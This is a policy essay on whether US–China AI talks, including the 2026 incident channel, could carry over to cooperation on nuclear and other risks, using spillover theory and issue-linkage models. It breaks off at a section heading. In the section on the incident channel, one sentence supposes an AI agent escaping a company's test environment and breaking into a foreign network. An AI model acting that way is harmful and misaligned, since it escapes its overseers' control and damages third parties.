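# Whether AI diplomacy carries over to other global risks: spillover, issue linkage and trust

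## AI diplomacy since 2023 and the question of carry-over

Since 2023 the United States and China have held government talks, on and off, about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The subjects include military use, the misuse of powerful models by criminals or terrorists, and accidents in which a system does something its makers did not intend. The two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and they are rivals in trade, technology and military power. They also share older dangers that neither can manage alone, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

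Talking about AI could make cooperation on those older dangers more likely, less likely, or neither, and this affects how much the talks are worth. If they build habits or trust that help elsewhere, they may be worth holding even when they produce little on AI itself. If they use up the time of the few officials who can make deals between Washington and Beijing, a modest AI agreement might not make up for the work on other dangers that it displaces. If they have no effect elsewhere, people should judge them by what they do about AI and stop presenting them as a first step towards wider cooperation.

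### Issue areas, regimes, cooperation and carry-over

*After Hegemony* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, defines an issue area roughly as a set of problems that governments handle in the same negotiations and through the same ministries, or ones that work closely together. The boundaries depend on what governments do, so they can change. When the United States gave its AI talks to its trade negotiators in 2026, for example, it made AI partly a trade issue.

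A regime is the set of rules, norms and procedures that governs one issue area among states. The nuclear non-proliferation regime has a treaty, inspectors and export controls, while the biological weapons ban has a treaty but no inspectors. The United States and China have no AI regime in this sense, only a forum for talks and a few statements.

Cooperation, again following Keohane, means that each government adjusts its policy because of what the other wants or is expected to do. In harmony, each government's preferred policy already suits the other, so neither has to adjust. A joint statement can reflect either one. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already set out that policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. If China already had the same policy, the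 statement recorded harmony, and neither government made a concession. The statement may still have been useful, since each government now has the other's word.

Carry-over is any effect that cooperation on one issue has on cooperation on another, whatever the mechanism. Let *N₁* be the amount of nuclear cooperation that occurs when two states also cooperate on AI, and *N₀* the amount that would have occurred in an otherwise identical world where they did not. Nobody can observe *N₀*. Carry-over from AI to nuclear weapons is *N₁ − N₀*, which can be positive, zero or negative.

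Negative carry-over is easy to overlook because it can happen without any conflict. Presidents spend only a few hours a year together, and a small number of officials prepare those meetings, so an AI item can displace a nuclear or health item from the agenda. A failed AI negotiation, or an accusation of cheating, could also sour talks on other subjects.

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their governments recognized a need for formal talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first official bilateral dialogue on AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of this early diplomacy as modest. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*,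 each side issued its own summary, and there was no joint statement, shared project or new set of rules. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American export controls on AI chips.

The choice of delegates probably did not help the talks. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings called this a mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

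Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, at their last meeting. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, it was still the only concrete bilateral understanding on AI in mid-2026. The Geneva channel ended with the change of US administration in January 2025. For more than a year, Washington showed little interest in reviving it, and the two governments dealt with AI mainly through disputes over chips and computing power.

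The talks revived when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that these were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, saying in a television interview reproduced by Geopolitechs that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

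Expectations for the next step were low. Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model (one of the most capable). Samm Sacks of the think tank New America also expected limited outcomes, but told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations about AI safety incidents would be an important start.

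Bessent proposed something close to that in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, when he offered Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not up for negotiation and that Beijing gave no immediate answer. The offer came during a round of economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

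Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 24 and 25 September. On the second day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the administration released a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its two AI items were a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's Foreign Ministry kept calling the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are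 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The same summit shows why carry-over is hard to detect. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, along with the AI channel, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Talks about AI alerts could have led to progress on military hotlines, but both leaders also wanted a calmer relationship that autumn, and that alone could have produced both agreements. The influence could also have run from the military talks to AI, or from trade to AI, since the AI proposal came up during trade consultations.

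Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and on the same day as three-way talks with Vladimir Putin that covered nuclear arms, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Public accounts of what the two presidents agreed on AI differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the main achievements of the trip, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. In it, Xi urges both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep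 AI under human control, and Trump's quoted remarks do not mention AI. Trump did speak about AI in Shenzhen, but he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The Chinese readout records a joint decision on another matter, an action plan for the wider relationship, so the omission is probably not just a matter of style. The two presidents may well have agreed on a principle in conversation without anyone writing it down. Bessent's wording also shifted within one interview. One version, human involvement in "any military decisions", would cover a ship's air defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile. The other, that no "major military operation" should start without a human, would not, and it is hard to think of a government that would refuse it.

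Other governments have meanwhile pursued AI diplomacy multilaterally. Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both the United States and China signed the closing declaration. South Korea, France and India hosted the summits that followed. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance with sessions set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Several governments have institutes that test advanced models, and in November 2024 these institutes formed an international network, without China. The Trump administration keeps its distance from much of this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

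### What the governments announced and what they have put into practice

| Commitment | Announced | State in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official AI talks | November 2023 | One meeting, in Geneva; lapsed in 2025 |
| Human control over nuclear use | November 2024 | A statement, with no published means of checking it |
| New AI dialogue | May 2026, with details in September | One round, in Manhattan; no public record of a separate November session |
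| Incident channel | September 2026 | Agreed; no public sign that it operates |
| Exchange of model-testing practices | November 2026, as an American expectation | No public record of an exchange |
| Humans in military AI decisions | November 2026, by the United States | No joint text |

The incident channel is the most practical item here. In a speech on 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what the receiving side should do after an alert. Berkowitz had noted the lack of a reporting threshold the day after the summit (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"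 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen nor the Chinese readout reports that the channel has opened. The two governments could have settled some of this in private, but on the public evidence the channel does not work yet.

These gaps matter more than they would for an ordinary hotline. Suppose an AI agent escapes an American company's test environment and breaks into a Chinese network. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States. A warning from Washington would help only if someone there recognized that the event should be reported, knew whom to call, and could expect the person who answered to believe it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche argued more generally in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes's summary, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side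 could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The White House wrote of a "next" exchange in the dialogue by November, which implies that it counts the Manhattan talks as the first. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Both governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, but it produced no published result on testing. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

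By the strict definition, there has been little cooperation on AI so far. Neither government has publicly changed an AI policy because of what the other wanted, except by agreeing to meet and to build a channel. Any carry-over up to December 2026 would therefore come mostly from talking, and would probably be small. A working channel, with named officials and a record of alerts sent and answered, would allow a much better test of whether cooperation carries over.

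The next chance to fill in the details is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne's list of business for their meeting includes final tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of a tariff truce, but not AI. The G20 as a whole is unlikely to take up AI, since the United States, as host, has asked the group not to govern it. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said in the summer that Washington was hollowing out the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Any progress on the incident channel in Miami would have to come from the Trump-Xi meeting.

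## Spillover: when one shared task creates pressure for another

If the incident channel opens, the officials who run it may find they need agreements on other subjects to do their job. An alert about an AI agent that has broken into a foreign network, for instance, soon raises the question of how the two governments treat computer intrusions in general. Political scientists call this pressure spillover. They developed the idea to explain why six West European countries put their coal and steel under common rules in 1952 and then signed a treaty for a general common market five years later.

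### From Mitrany's functionalism to neofunctionalism

The political theorist David Mitrany set out an older theory, functionalism, in *A Working Peace System* (1943). Mitrany argued that governments that would never agree on a world constitution could still agree to run particular services together, such as railways, shipping or disease control. He thought each service should have its own body, with only the members and powers the job required. People would come to value these bodies, and a war would deprive them of services they relied on. Mitrany expected success in one field to encourage similar work in others, but said little about who would make that happen.

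Ernst Haas, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), and Leon Lindberg, in a 1963 book on the European Economic Community, tried to add the people missing from Mitrany's theory. Their own theory is called neofunctionalism. Niemann and Schmitter, in *Neofunctionalism* (2009), consider the name partly mistaken because Haas and Lindberg broke with Mitrany on several points. Mitrany thought that the task determined the form of the organisation, but Haas and Lindberg thought that an organisation, once it existed, would pursue aims of its own. They looked to elites rather than to popular support, as Mitrany had, and thought that the public would mostly go along. They also wrote about regions, in practice Western Europe, whereas Mitrany set no geographical limit.

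They also wanted to explain integration, which is more ambitious than cooperation. Haas defined it as a process in which political actors shift their loyalties, expectations and activities towards a new centre with authority over the existing states. Lindberg's more cautious definition left out loyalties.

### How coal and steel were supposed to lead to a common market

Under the 1951 treaty, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg abolished tariffs on coal and steel among themselves and gave a new High Authority the power to police the market. Neofunctionalists describe four ways this step could lead to others, each driven by different actors.

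Functional spillover occurs when governments can achieve their original goal only by taking further joint action, which may in turn require more. In the standard example, national railways charged for coal that crossed a border as if it had started a second journey there, so foreign coal stayed expensive even without a tariff. To get the market they had agreed to create, governments also had to change rail rates. The interdependence of the two tasks created the pressure, but transport ministers still had to recognize it and act.

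Political spillover happens when national elites decide they can no longer solve their problems at home. Haas wrote mostly about firms, trade unions and parties. A steelmaker or a miners' union starts to lobby the High Authority as well as its own government and, if it benefits, asks for more joint policy. Haas emphasized the German Social Democrats, who opposed the coal and steel treaty in 1952 but voted for the common market in 1957.

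Lindberg paid more attention to civil servants. The Community's committees and working groups brought thousands of national officials into regular contact, and he expected them to begin looking for solutions together instead of only defending their governments' instructions. Niemann later distinguished this process from lobbying by interest groups and called it social spillover.

The staff of the joint institution drive cultivated spillover. Officials at the High Authority, and later at the European Commission, stood to gain authority whenever integration advanced. They could point out functional links that governments had missed, recruit allies among interest groups, and broker package deals in which each government conceded one issue and gained on a related one.

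The actual history is less tidy. The Dutch foreign minister, Johan Willem Beyen, proposed a customs union in December 1952, before the common market in coal opened. Dutch trade interests probably explain the proposal better than anything the coal and steel community had done by then.

### Testing the premises

As an argument, early neofunctionalism has three premises:

1. Tasks are interdependent, so governments that share one task cannot do it properly without sharing others.
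2. Interest groups and officials gain from the first step, notice that they gain, and learn to look for joint solutions.
3. A joint institution wants more authority and has the means to press for it.

Haas concluded that integration would spread more or less automatically. In 1958 he expected a European political community before the end of the common market's twelve-year transition, but this did not happen. As Niemann and Schmitter point out, neofunctionalists had dropped the deadline by the early 1960s, so the theory's premises should be assessed separately from that prediction.

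Interdependence clearly matters in some cases, but people have to believe in it. When governments stop checking passports at the borders between them, each has a reason to care about the others' visa and asylum rules, since a person admitted by one can travel to all. Niemann and Schmitter treat this as a case of strong functional pressure, but add that governments may have overrated the link, because Europe's internal borders had always been porous. Governments acted on a shared belief that open borders required cooperation on visas and asylum.

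Governments can also see spillover coming and refuse the first step. In the negotiations that led to the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, several governments saw advantages in letting the Community negotiate for them on trade in services, but they feared that the Commission would then use this power to open services markets inside Europe. They therefore kept services out of the Community's negotiating powers. Rivals have even more reason than allies to fear this kind of spillover.

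Spillover may feed on itself because each issue brought under joint rules could be linked to any issue already there. With *n* issues, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be linked. The political scientist Paul Pierson noted that four issues make six pairs and eight make twenty-eight, which may help to explain why European integration sped up in the 1980s. The formula also suggests a slow start, since a single issue forms no pairs.

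Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist writing in the mid-1960s, thought that interdependence had this effect only in matters of welfare. A government will accept a loss on coal for a gain on steel because it can measure both in money. Security and national standing, which Hoffmann called high politics, cannot be measured this way, and a government that misjudges them may not get a second chance. The French parliament had rejected a European army in 1954, although the coal and steel community was already running. Later experience mostly supports Hoffmann. According to Bergmann and Niemann (2018), in *From Neo-Functional Peace to a Logic of Spillover in EU External Policy*, functional pressure from the single market has been largely absent in security and defence, where integration has lagged. This makes it less likely that talks on AI testing will lead to arms control.

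The premise about institutions had its hardest test in 1965. France badly wanted a permanent way to pay for the common farm policy. The Commission tied this to independent revenue for the Community and a larger budgetary role for the European Parliament. President Charles de Gaulle refused, and French ministers stayed away from the Council, where the governments took their decisions, until January 1966. The empty-chair crisis, as it became known, ended in the Luxembourg compromise, which in practice let a government hold up a majority vote on any matter it considered very important.

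The Commission had pushed cultivated spillover as far as it could and lost. But the farm policy and the customs union survived the crisis, and the Community's tasks kept growing over the following decades. The crisis seems to show that an ambitious institution can help advance integration when the large member states are willing or indifferent, but can do little when one of them is determined to stop it.

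Andrew Moravcsik doubted that the institution mattered much even in good times. *The Choice for Europe* (1998) explains the main European treaties by the economic interests of each country's producers, hard bargaining between governments, and a wish to lock in the result. On this view, governments delegate power because it suits them, and the Commission's skill adds little. A neofunctionalist can answer that this approach omits the years between the big treaty negotiations, when courts, committees and lobbyists change what governments want from the next treaty. That answer is fair for Europe, but where no institution is at work between the leaders' bargains, Moravcsik's account explains nearly all of the outcome.

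Haas came to share many of these doubts. After de Gaulle, he allowed for the "dramatic political actor" who puts national aims ahead of economic ones. In the mid-1970s, when growth had slowed and governments had become defensive, he called the theory obsolete and urged scholars to study interdependence in general. Interest in the theory revived along with European integration in the 1980s. In a new introduction to *The Uniting of Europe* in 2004, Haas judged that revised versions had made the theory "no longer obsolescent".

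The revised versions of the theory are more modest. Niemann treats integration as the result of pressures for it and forces against it, such as attachment to sovereignty and domestic constraints. On this view, spillover happens under certain conditions, and the theory's value depends on whether those conditions can be stated in advance. Niemann and Schmitter have tried to state them, which has made the theory less simple.

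### What else can happen, and the functional paradox

Philippe Schmitter, a student of Haas, also asked what governments do when a joint task runs into trouble and they do not extend it. The table lists Schmitter's alternatives, each with a European case that roughly fits.

| Outcome | What governments do | A case that roughly fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spill-around | Set up more specialised bodies, each strictly between governments | Foreign policy coordination from 1970, outside the Community's institutions |
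| Build-up | Give the joint body more authority over the tasks it already has | Majority voting on single market rules, from 1987 |
| Muddle-about | Keep cooperating without changing the institutions | The Community in the years after the empty-chair crisis |
| Spill-back | Withdraw from earlier commitments | Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 |
| Encapsulation | Settle into a stable routine that maintains itself and does not grow | The commission for navigation on the Rhine, founded in 1815 |

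Cooperation can still succeed when it is encapsulated, meaning that it stays within its original task. The Rhine commission has helped ships use the river for two centuries, which is all its members asked it to do.

In 1971 Schmitter described the functional paradox. Governments reach a first agreement more easily when a matter is more technical and less political, but that agreement is then less likely to change much in their countries or their relations. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the Universal Postal Union throughout the Cold War, but nobody credits their membership with leading to arms control. Haas had thought in 1961 that issues needed to be free of political controversy to spill over. Schmitter came to think that some controversy was necessary, because people mobilize for a wider agreement only when the narrow one affects something they care about.

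This is a problem for anyone who plans to begin with small, technical steps, because the features that make those steps possible also limit what they can lead to.

### Belgrade and Pristina

Most evidence for spillover comes from countries that were already allies, so the talks between Serbia and Kosovo are a harder case. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and Serbia does not recognize it. In March 2011 the EU diplomat Robert Cooper opened a dialogue in Brussels on practical matters, including freedom of movement and Kosovo's customs stamps. In October 2012 the two prime ministers took over the talks, meeting the EU's foreign policy chief almost every month.

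In a 2016 article, Gezim Visoka and John Doyle called the result a "neo-functional peace". In their account, agreement on movement and customs stamps created pressure to settle how to manage the border, which forced the two sides to discuss who should govern northern Kosovo, where most people are Serbs. The EU helped by drafting texts vague enough for each government to present as a success at home. Visoka and Doyle also thought that the technical talks had built confidence and a sense of mutual commitment.

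Bergmann and Niemann accept that the EU began with easier issues and that vague drafting made agreement possible, but they dispute most of the rest. Belgrade and Pristina interpreted the agreements in radically different ways and were slow to carry them out, and other studies of the dialogue found little growth in trust. Serbia's government changed its tactics because it wanted to join the EU, and it still tried to keep Kosovo out of UNESCO and international football. Bergmann and Niemann also find no good evidence that the EU planned the move from technical to political talks. Its negotiators gradually realized that almost every technical question depended on the status of the north, and that only the leaders could deal with that.

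They also doubt that starting with practical issues is distinctively neofunctionalist. Martti Ahtisaari did much the same as UN mediator in 2006, when he took up local government and the protection of religious sites before Kosovo's final status. Those talks ended without a settlement. When the EU took a similar approach in 2011, it had a more immediate reward to offer, because Serbia had applied for membership and could not get much further without progress on Kosovo.

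Bergmann and Niemann make the stronger case, at least on trust. Both governments could sign because the wording was vague, which also let them disagree later about what they had agreed to. In 2013 the prime ministers agreed on an association of Serb-majority municipalities in Kosovo, but it still did not exist ten years later.

Visoka and Doyle seem to be right that one task led to another. But the pressure led the two governments towards the dispute that divided them most, over who rules the north, rather than towards new subjects on which cooperation would have been easier. If this is generally true of adversaries, technical talks between them may lead to a confrontation over their main dispute as readily as to a wider agreement.

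### The US–China AI dialogue against the conditions

Neofunctionalism fits the AI dialogue badly. Niemann and Schmitter note that the theory assumes democracies with developed and varied economies, in which interest groups can organize and press their governments. Mitrany's version does not require democracies or a regional setting, so it applies more easily. But Mitrany relied on services whose benefits ordinary people would notice, and few people will notice an incident channel, especially if it works.

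The tasks are interdependent to a degree. AI bears on the command of nuclear weapons, for example, and on the misuse of biology. But functional spillover requires a stronger dependence, in which the AI task fails unless the governments also act on the other matter. An incident channel can operate well without an arms control treaty. It would be harder to operate without some understanding on cyberattacks or a working line between the two militaries, so spillover is more likely in those areas.

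A more ambitious AI agreement would create stronger pressure to discuss an awkward subject, American export controls. To check a limit on the training of advanced models, for instance, inspectors would probably have to know who owns the chips and where they are. That would lead the talks into the dispute over those controls, as talks about customs stamps led Serbia and Kosovo to the status of the north. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reported, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

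Some American officials expect the agenda to grow. Bessent said in November that progress in AI would increase "the need to engage in new areas of risk management", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, the same article reports, he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cost the United States its lead. The White House has also warned against a drift towards global governance. Like the governments at Amsterdam, Washington recognises that a first step could lead to wider cooperation and is trying to limit that in advance.

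Hardly anyone outside government has a strong reason to push for further cooperation. In the 1980s, large European companies lobbied together for the single market because one set of product rules would be cheaper for them than twelve. No comparable lobby of American and Chinese AI companies seems to exist. The gains from fewer accidents are uncertain and spread across the industry, while the advantage of being ahead is obvious to each company. Bessent has told American labs that their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

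Officials have not had much chance to learn from one another either. According to Niemann and Schmitter, such learning tends to happen when there is time, enough expertise and little distrust of important members, and when the issues have not become politically charged. The public record shows only two rounds of official AI talks, and a different department led the American side each time. The second round took place within trade consultations that were already in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so the trade negotiators meet often and may have learned to work together. They do not handle nuclear weapons or pandemics, though, and any habits they form will probably benefit trade first.

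The largest gap is the lack of an institution. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI that each government published in September, and they do not mention a joint staff. Nobody has the job of noticing links between AI and other issues and pressing both governments to act on them. No outsider can offer Washington and Beijing a reward comparable to what the EU could offer Serbia.

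Given these conditions, the theory predicts little spillover from the current dialogue. Encapsulation or muddle-about is more likely, with a narrow channel surviving because it requires little of either government. The 2026 summits also partly resemble spill-around, since they produced an AI dialogue, an incident channel and bodies for trade and investment without any common authority over them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* described the trade boards announced in May as a management device that excluded AI and advanced chips. The trade consultations now include AI, but not chip controls.

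The functional paradox applies here too. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. This is probably the easiest agreement to reach, but because the information isn't sensitive, exchanging it would give neither government much reason to seek another agreement.

A serious accident could change the forecast. Bergmann and Niemann note that the EU's failures in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s led it to develop a military role, so a crisis can lead governments to cooperate more closely even when they handle it badly. Hoffmann expected outside shocks to divide governments. Between rivals, division seems at least as likely as cooperation, particularly if each suspects the other of causing the accident.

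Spillover, if it occurs, should be recognizable by who asks for the next agreement and why. Officials who run the AI channel, or companies that depend on it, would say that it cannot work without action on another issue, and governments would then act on that issue. New nuclear talks after a friendly summit would count only if someone had needed them to make the AI arrangement work.

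## Issue linkage: trading and enforcing across issues

Spillover starts when cooperation on one issue turns out to require cooperation on another. Governments can also choose to link two issues that they could settle separately. For example, the United States could let Chinese companies buy better AI chips in return for China letting foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories. Inspections don't require chip sales, so the two would be linked only because both governments agreed to the trade.

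Governments can use issue linkage to bargain or to enforce agreements. In bargaining, they exchange a concession on one issue for a concession on another. In enforcement, they make cooperation on one issue depend on good behaviour on another, so a government that cheats on either loses cooperation on both. Linkage needs fewer favourable conditions than spillover. It can work without a joint institution, lobbies or years of contact between officials, as long as the leaders have something to trade. It is therefore a more plausible way for AI diplomacy between Washington and Beijing to carry over to other risks.

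Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, counts a deal as linkage only if the governments could have negotiated the issues separately. Shipping, fishing and drilling all use the same stretch of ocean, so a treaty that covers them together may contain no linkage. A military alliance with a trade clause counts as linkage because states usually make alliances and trade agreements separately.

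### Trades and threats

Ernst Haas distinguished tactical from substantive linkage in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), after turning from European integration to global negotiations over money, the oceans and technology. In tactical linkage, negotiators combine issues to gain leverage or to compensate each other. Substantive linkage rests on a shared belief that the issues affect one another. Betts (2006) explains in *Conceptualising Interconnections in Global Governance* that, for Haas, this belief need not be true but must prevail among policymakers.

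If American and Chinese officials both came to believe that an AI agent could disable a nuclear early-warning system, they would have a substantive reason to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. AI and soybeans have no such connection, but negotiators could still link them in a tactical deal. Betts doubts that such deals work well unless the issues are already connected in a way that makes the offer persuasive. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, does not think an existing connection is necessary, and his main case, in which the United States tied Japanese textiles to the return of an island, supports his view.

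Governments may also link issues more or less willingly. In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) used simple two-player games to separate mutual linkage, where both governments would do worse by acting independently, from linkage that rests on coercion or threats. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979), Tollison and Willett noted that most of the well-known cases of their day looked like the second kind, in which a country with leverage on one issue tried to use it on others. They thought the economics of exchange offered another reason to link issues.

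Take two possible agreements between countries A and B, with gains and losses measured against having no agreement.

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agreement | +5 | −2 |
| Second agreement | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

B rejects the first agreement and A rejects the second, although each would produce a net gain of 3 for the two countries combined. The package leaves both better off, so both can sign. Cash would work too, since A could pay B 3 to accept the first agreement and still gain. But governments rarely like to be seen selling security concessions, so they trade them for concessions on another issue. Some are less reluctant. Poast recounts that when American officials asked the president of Yemen to set up a rehabilitation programme for Yemeni detainees from Guantánamo Bay, he asked how many dollars they would bring.

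A threat could force through the first agreement without the second. Suppose A threatens to impose a tariff that would cost B 4 unless B agrees. B accepts the loss of 2 to avoid the loss of 4, and ends up worse off than before the threat. That is the basic difference between a threat and an exchange, but whether B ends up worse off depends on the baseline. If Washington relaxed its chip controls in return for AI inspections, Americans would probably see a concession, while Chinese officials might see the partial return of something the United States should never have taken away.

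Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argued that adding an issue can create room for a deal, but can also destroy that room or shift the gains to one side. If A's legislature insisted on adding a third issue worth 1 to A and −4 to B, the package above would give A 4 and B −1, and B would refuse a deal it had been ready to sign. Extra parties can have the same effects. A bargain over chipmaking equipment, for instance, would need the Dutch and Japanese governments, which license exports of some of the most important machines, and each might want something in return.

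Even a good package can fail after it is signed. If A carries out the second agreement first, B already has its gain of 5 and would do better to skip its own concession. A therefore needs a way to make B keep its side of the deal.

### Using one agreement to enforce another

No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise about AI. Each will keep it only if it would lose more than it gained by cheating. In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed a similar problem among firms that compete in several markets. A firm that breaks a price-fixing agreement in one market may face retaliation in all of them. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, applied the idea to governments.

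In Spagnolo's model, two governments repeatedly face several issues at once. On each issue, both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. If one cheats on an issue, cooperation on that issue ends for good, and under linkage it also ends on every linked issue.

Let *g* be the one-time gain from cheating and *l* the loss in each later period once cooperation has ended. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with this one. The future losses are then worth *lδ* + *lδ²* + *lδ³* and so on, which adds up to *l* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation holds if

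*g* ≤ *l* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

With *δ* = 0.6, the multiplier *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is 1.5. Suppose that a state gains 2 by cheating on an AI agreement and 5 by cheating on a nuclear agreement, and loses 3 per period for each agreement that collapses.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Future loss | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 2 | 4.5 | Holds |
| Nuclear alone | 5 | 4.5 | Fails |
| Both, pooled | 7 | 9 | Holds |
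| Both, pooled, with a nuclear gain of 8 | 10 | 9 | Both fail |

The pooled gain is 7 because a government that will lose both agreements for breaking one may as well break both. On its own, the AI agreement has 2.5 more deterrence than it needs, which Spagnolo calls slack enforcing power, and the nuclear agreement is 0.5 short. Pooling lets the AI agreement's surplus cover the nuclear agreement's shortfall. This is direct positive carry-over, since the nuclear agreement could not exist without the AI one.

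In the last row, the temptation to cheat on the nuclear agreement rises to 8, more than the slack can cover. The AI agreement would hold by itself, but in the package it collapses too. Pooling also makes the AI agreement more sensitive to short-term thinking. Alone, it holds for any *δ* of at least 0.4, while the pooled agreement in the third row needs about 0.54. If *δ* fell to 0.5 because a leader facing an election or a succession fight cared less about the future, the AI agreement would survive alone but not in the package.

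The governments in Spagnolo's model know all these numbers, so they would never pool agreements that were going to fail. For them linkage is an option they can decline, so rules against it only do harm. His example is the world trade rules that forbid governments to use trade sanctions to enforce agreements on other matters. Real governments have to guess the numbers, and the temptation to break an agreement may grow after they sign it. For instance, a breakthrough in missile defence could make breaking a nuclear limit much more attractive.

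The calculations so far assume that the issues are separable, meaning that what happens on one does not change the value of the other. Linkage works even better if the issues are substitutes. An AI incident channel and a military hotline are probably partial substitutes, because either could carry an urgent message if the other failed. Losing both would hurt more than the sum of losing each alone, so a government that expected to lose both would have more reason to comply.

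Agreements are harder to enforce when they are complements, meaning that breaking one makes breaking the other more valuable. Suppose cheating on either of two agreements gains a government 4 now but loses it 4.5 later, so each agreement holds alone. If one limits AI for tracking submarines and the other limits missiles, breaking both might gain 10 instead of 8, because each advantage makes the other more useful. The combined future loss is only 9, so the government would break both. Keeping the agreements in separate treaties does not help, since the same government can still cheat on both at once.

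According to Spagnolo, linkage can therefore still be the best arrangement for complements, with one exception. If independent agencies ran the two policies, as central banks run monetary policy, each might consider only its own gain of 4 and keep to its agreement. Linkage can do harm if it prevents governments from delegating the policies to such agencies, particularly when neither agreement has much slack to help enforce the other. The exception probably matters little for the AI dialogue, because neither president seems likely to give an independent agency control over nuclear forces or frontier AI.

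Climate economists have proposed several ways to use issue linkage for enforcement. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes one proposal to impose trade sanctions on countries that do not cut emissions and another to exclude them from joint research. The second addresses free riding because governments can exclude a country from joint research even though they cannot exclude it from the benefits of a more stable climate. AI safety has the same free-rider problem, since fewer accidents would also benefit countries that did nothing to prevent them.

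### What alliance negotiations show

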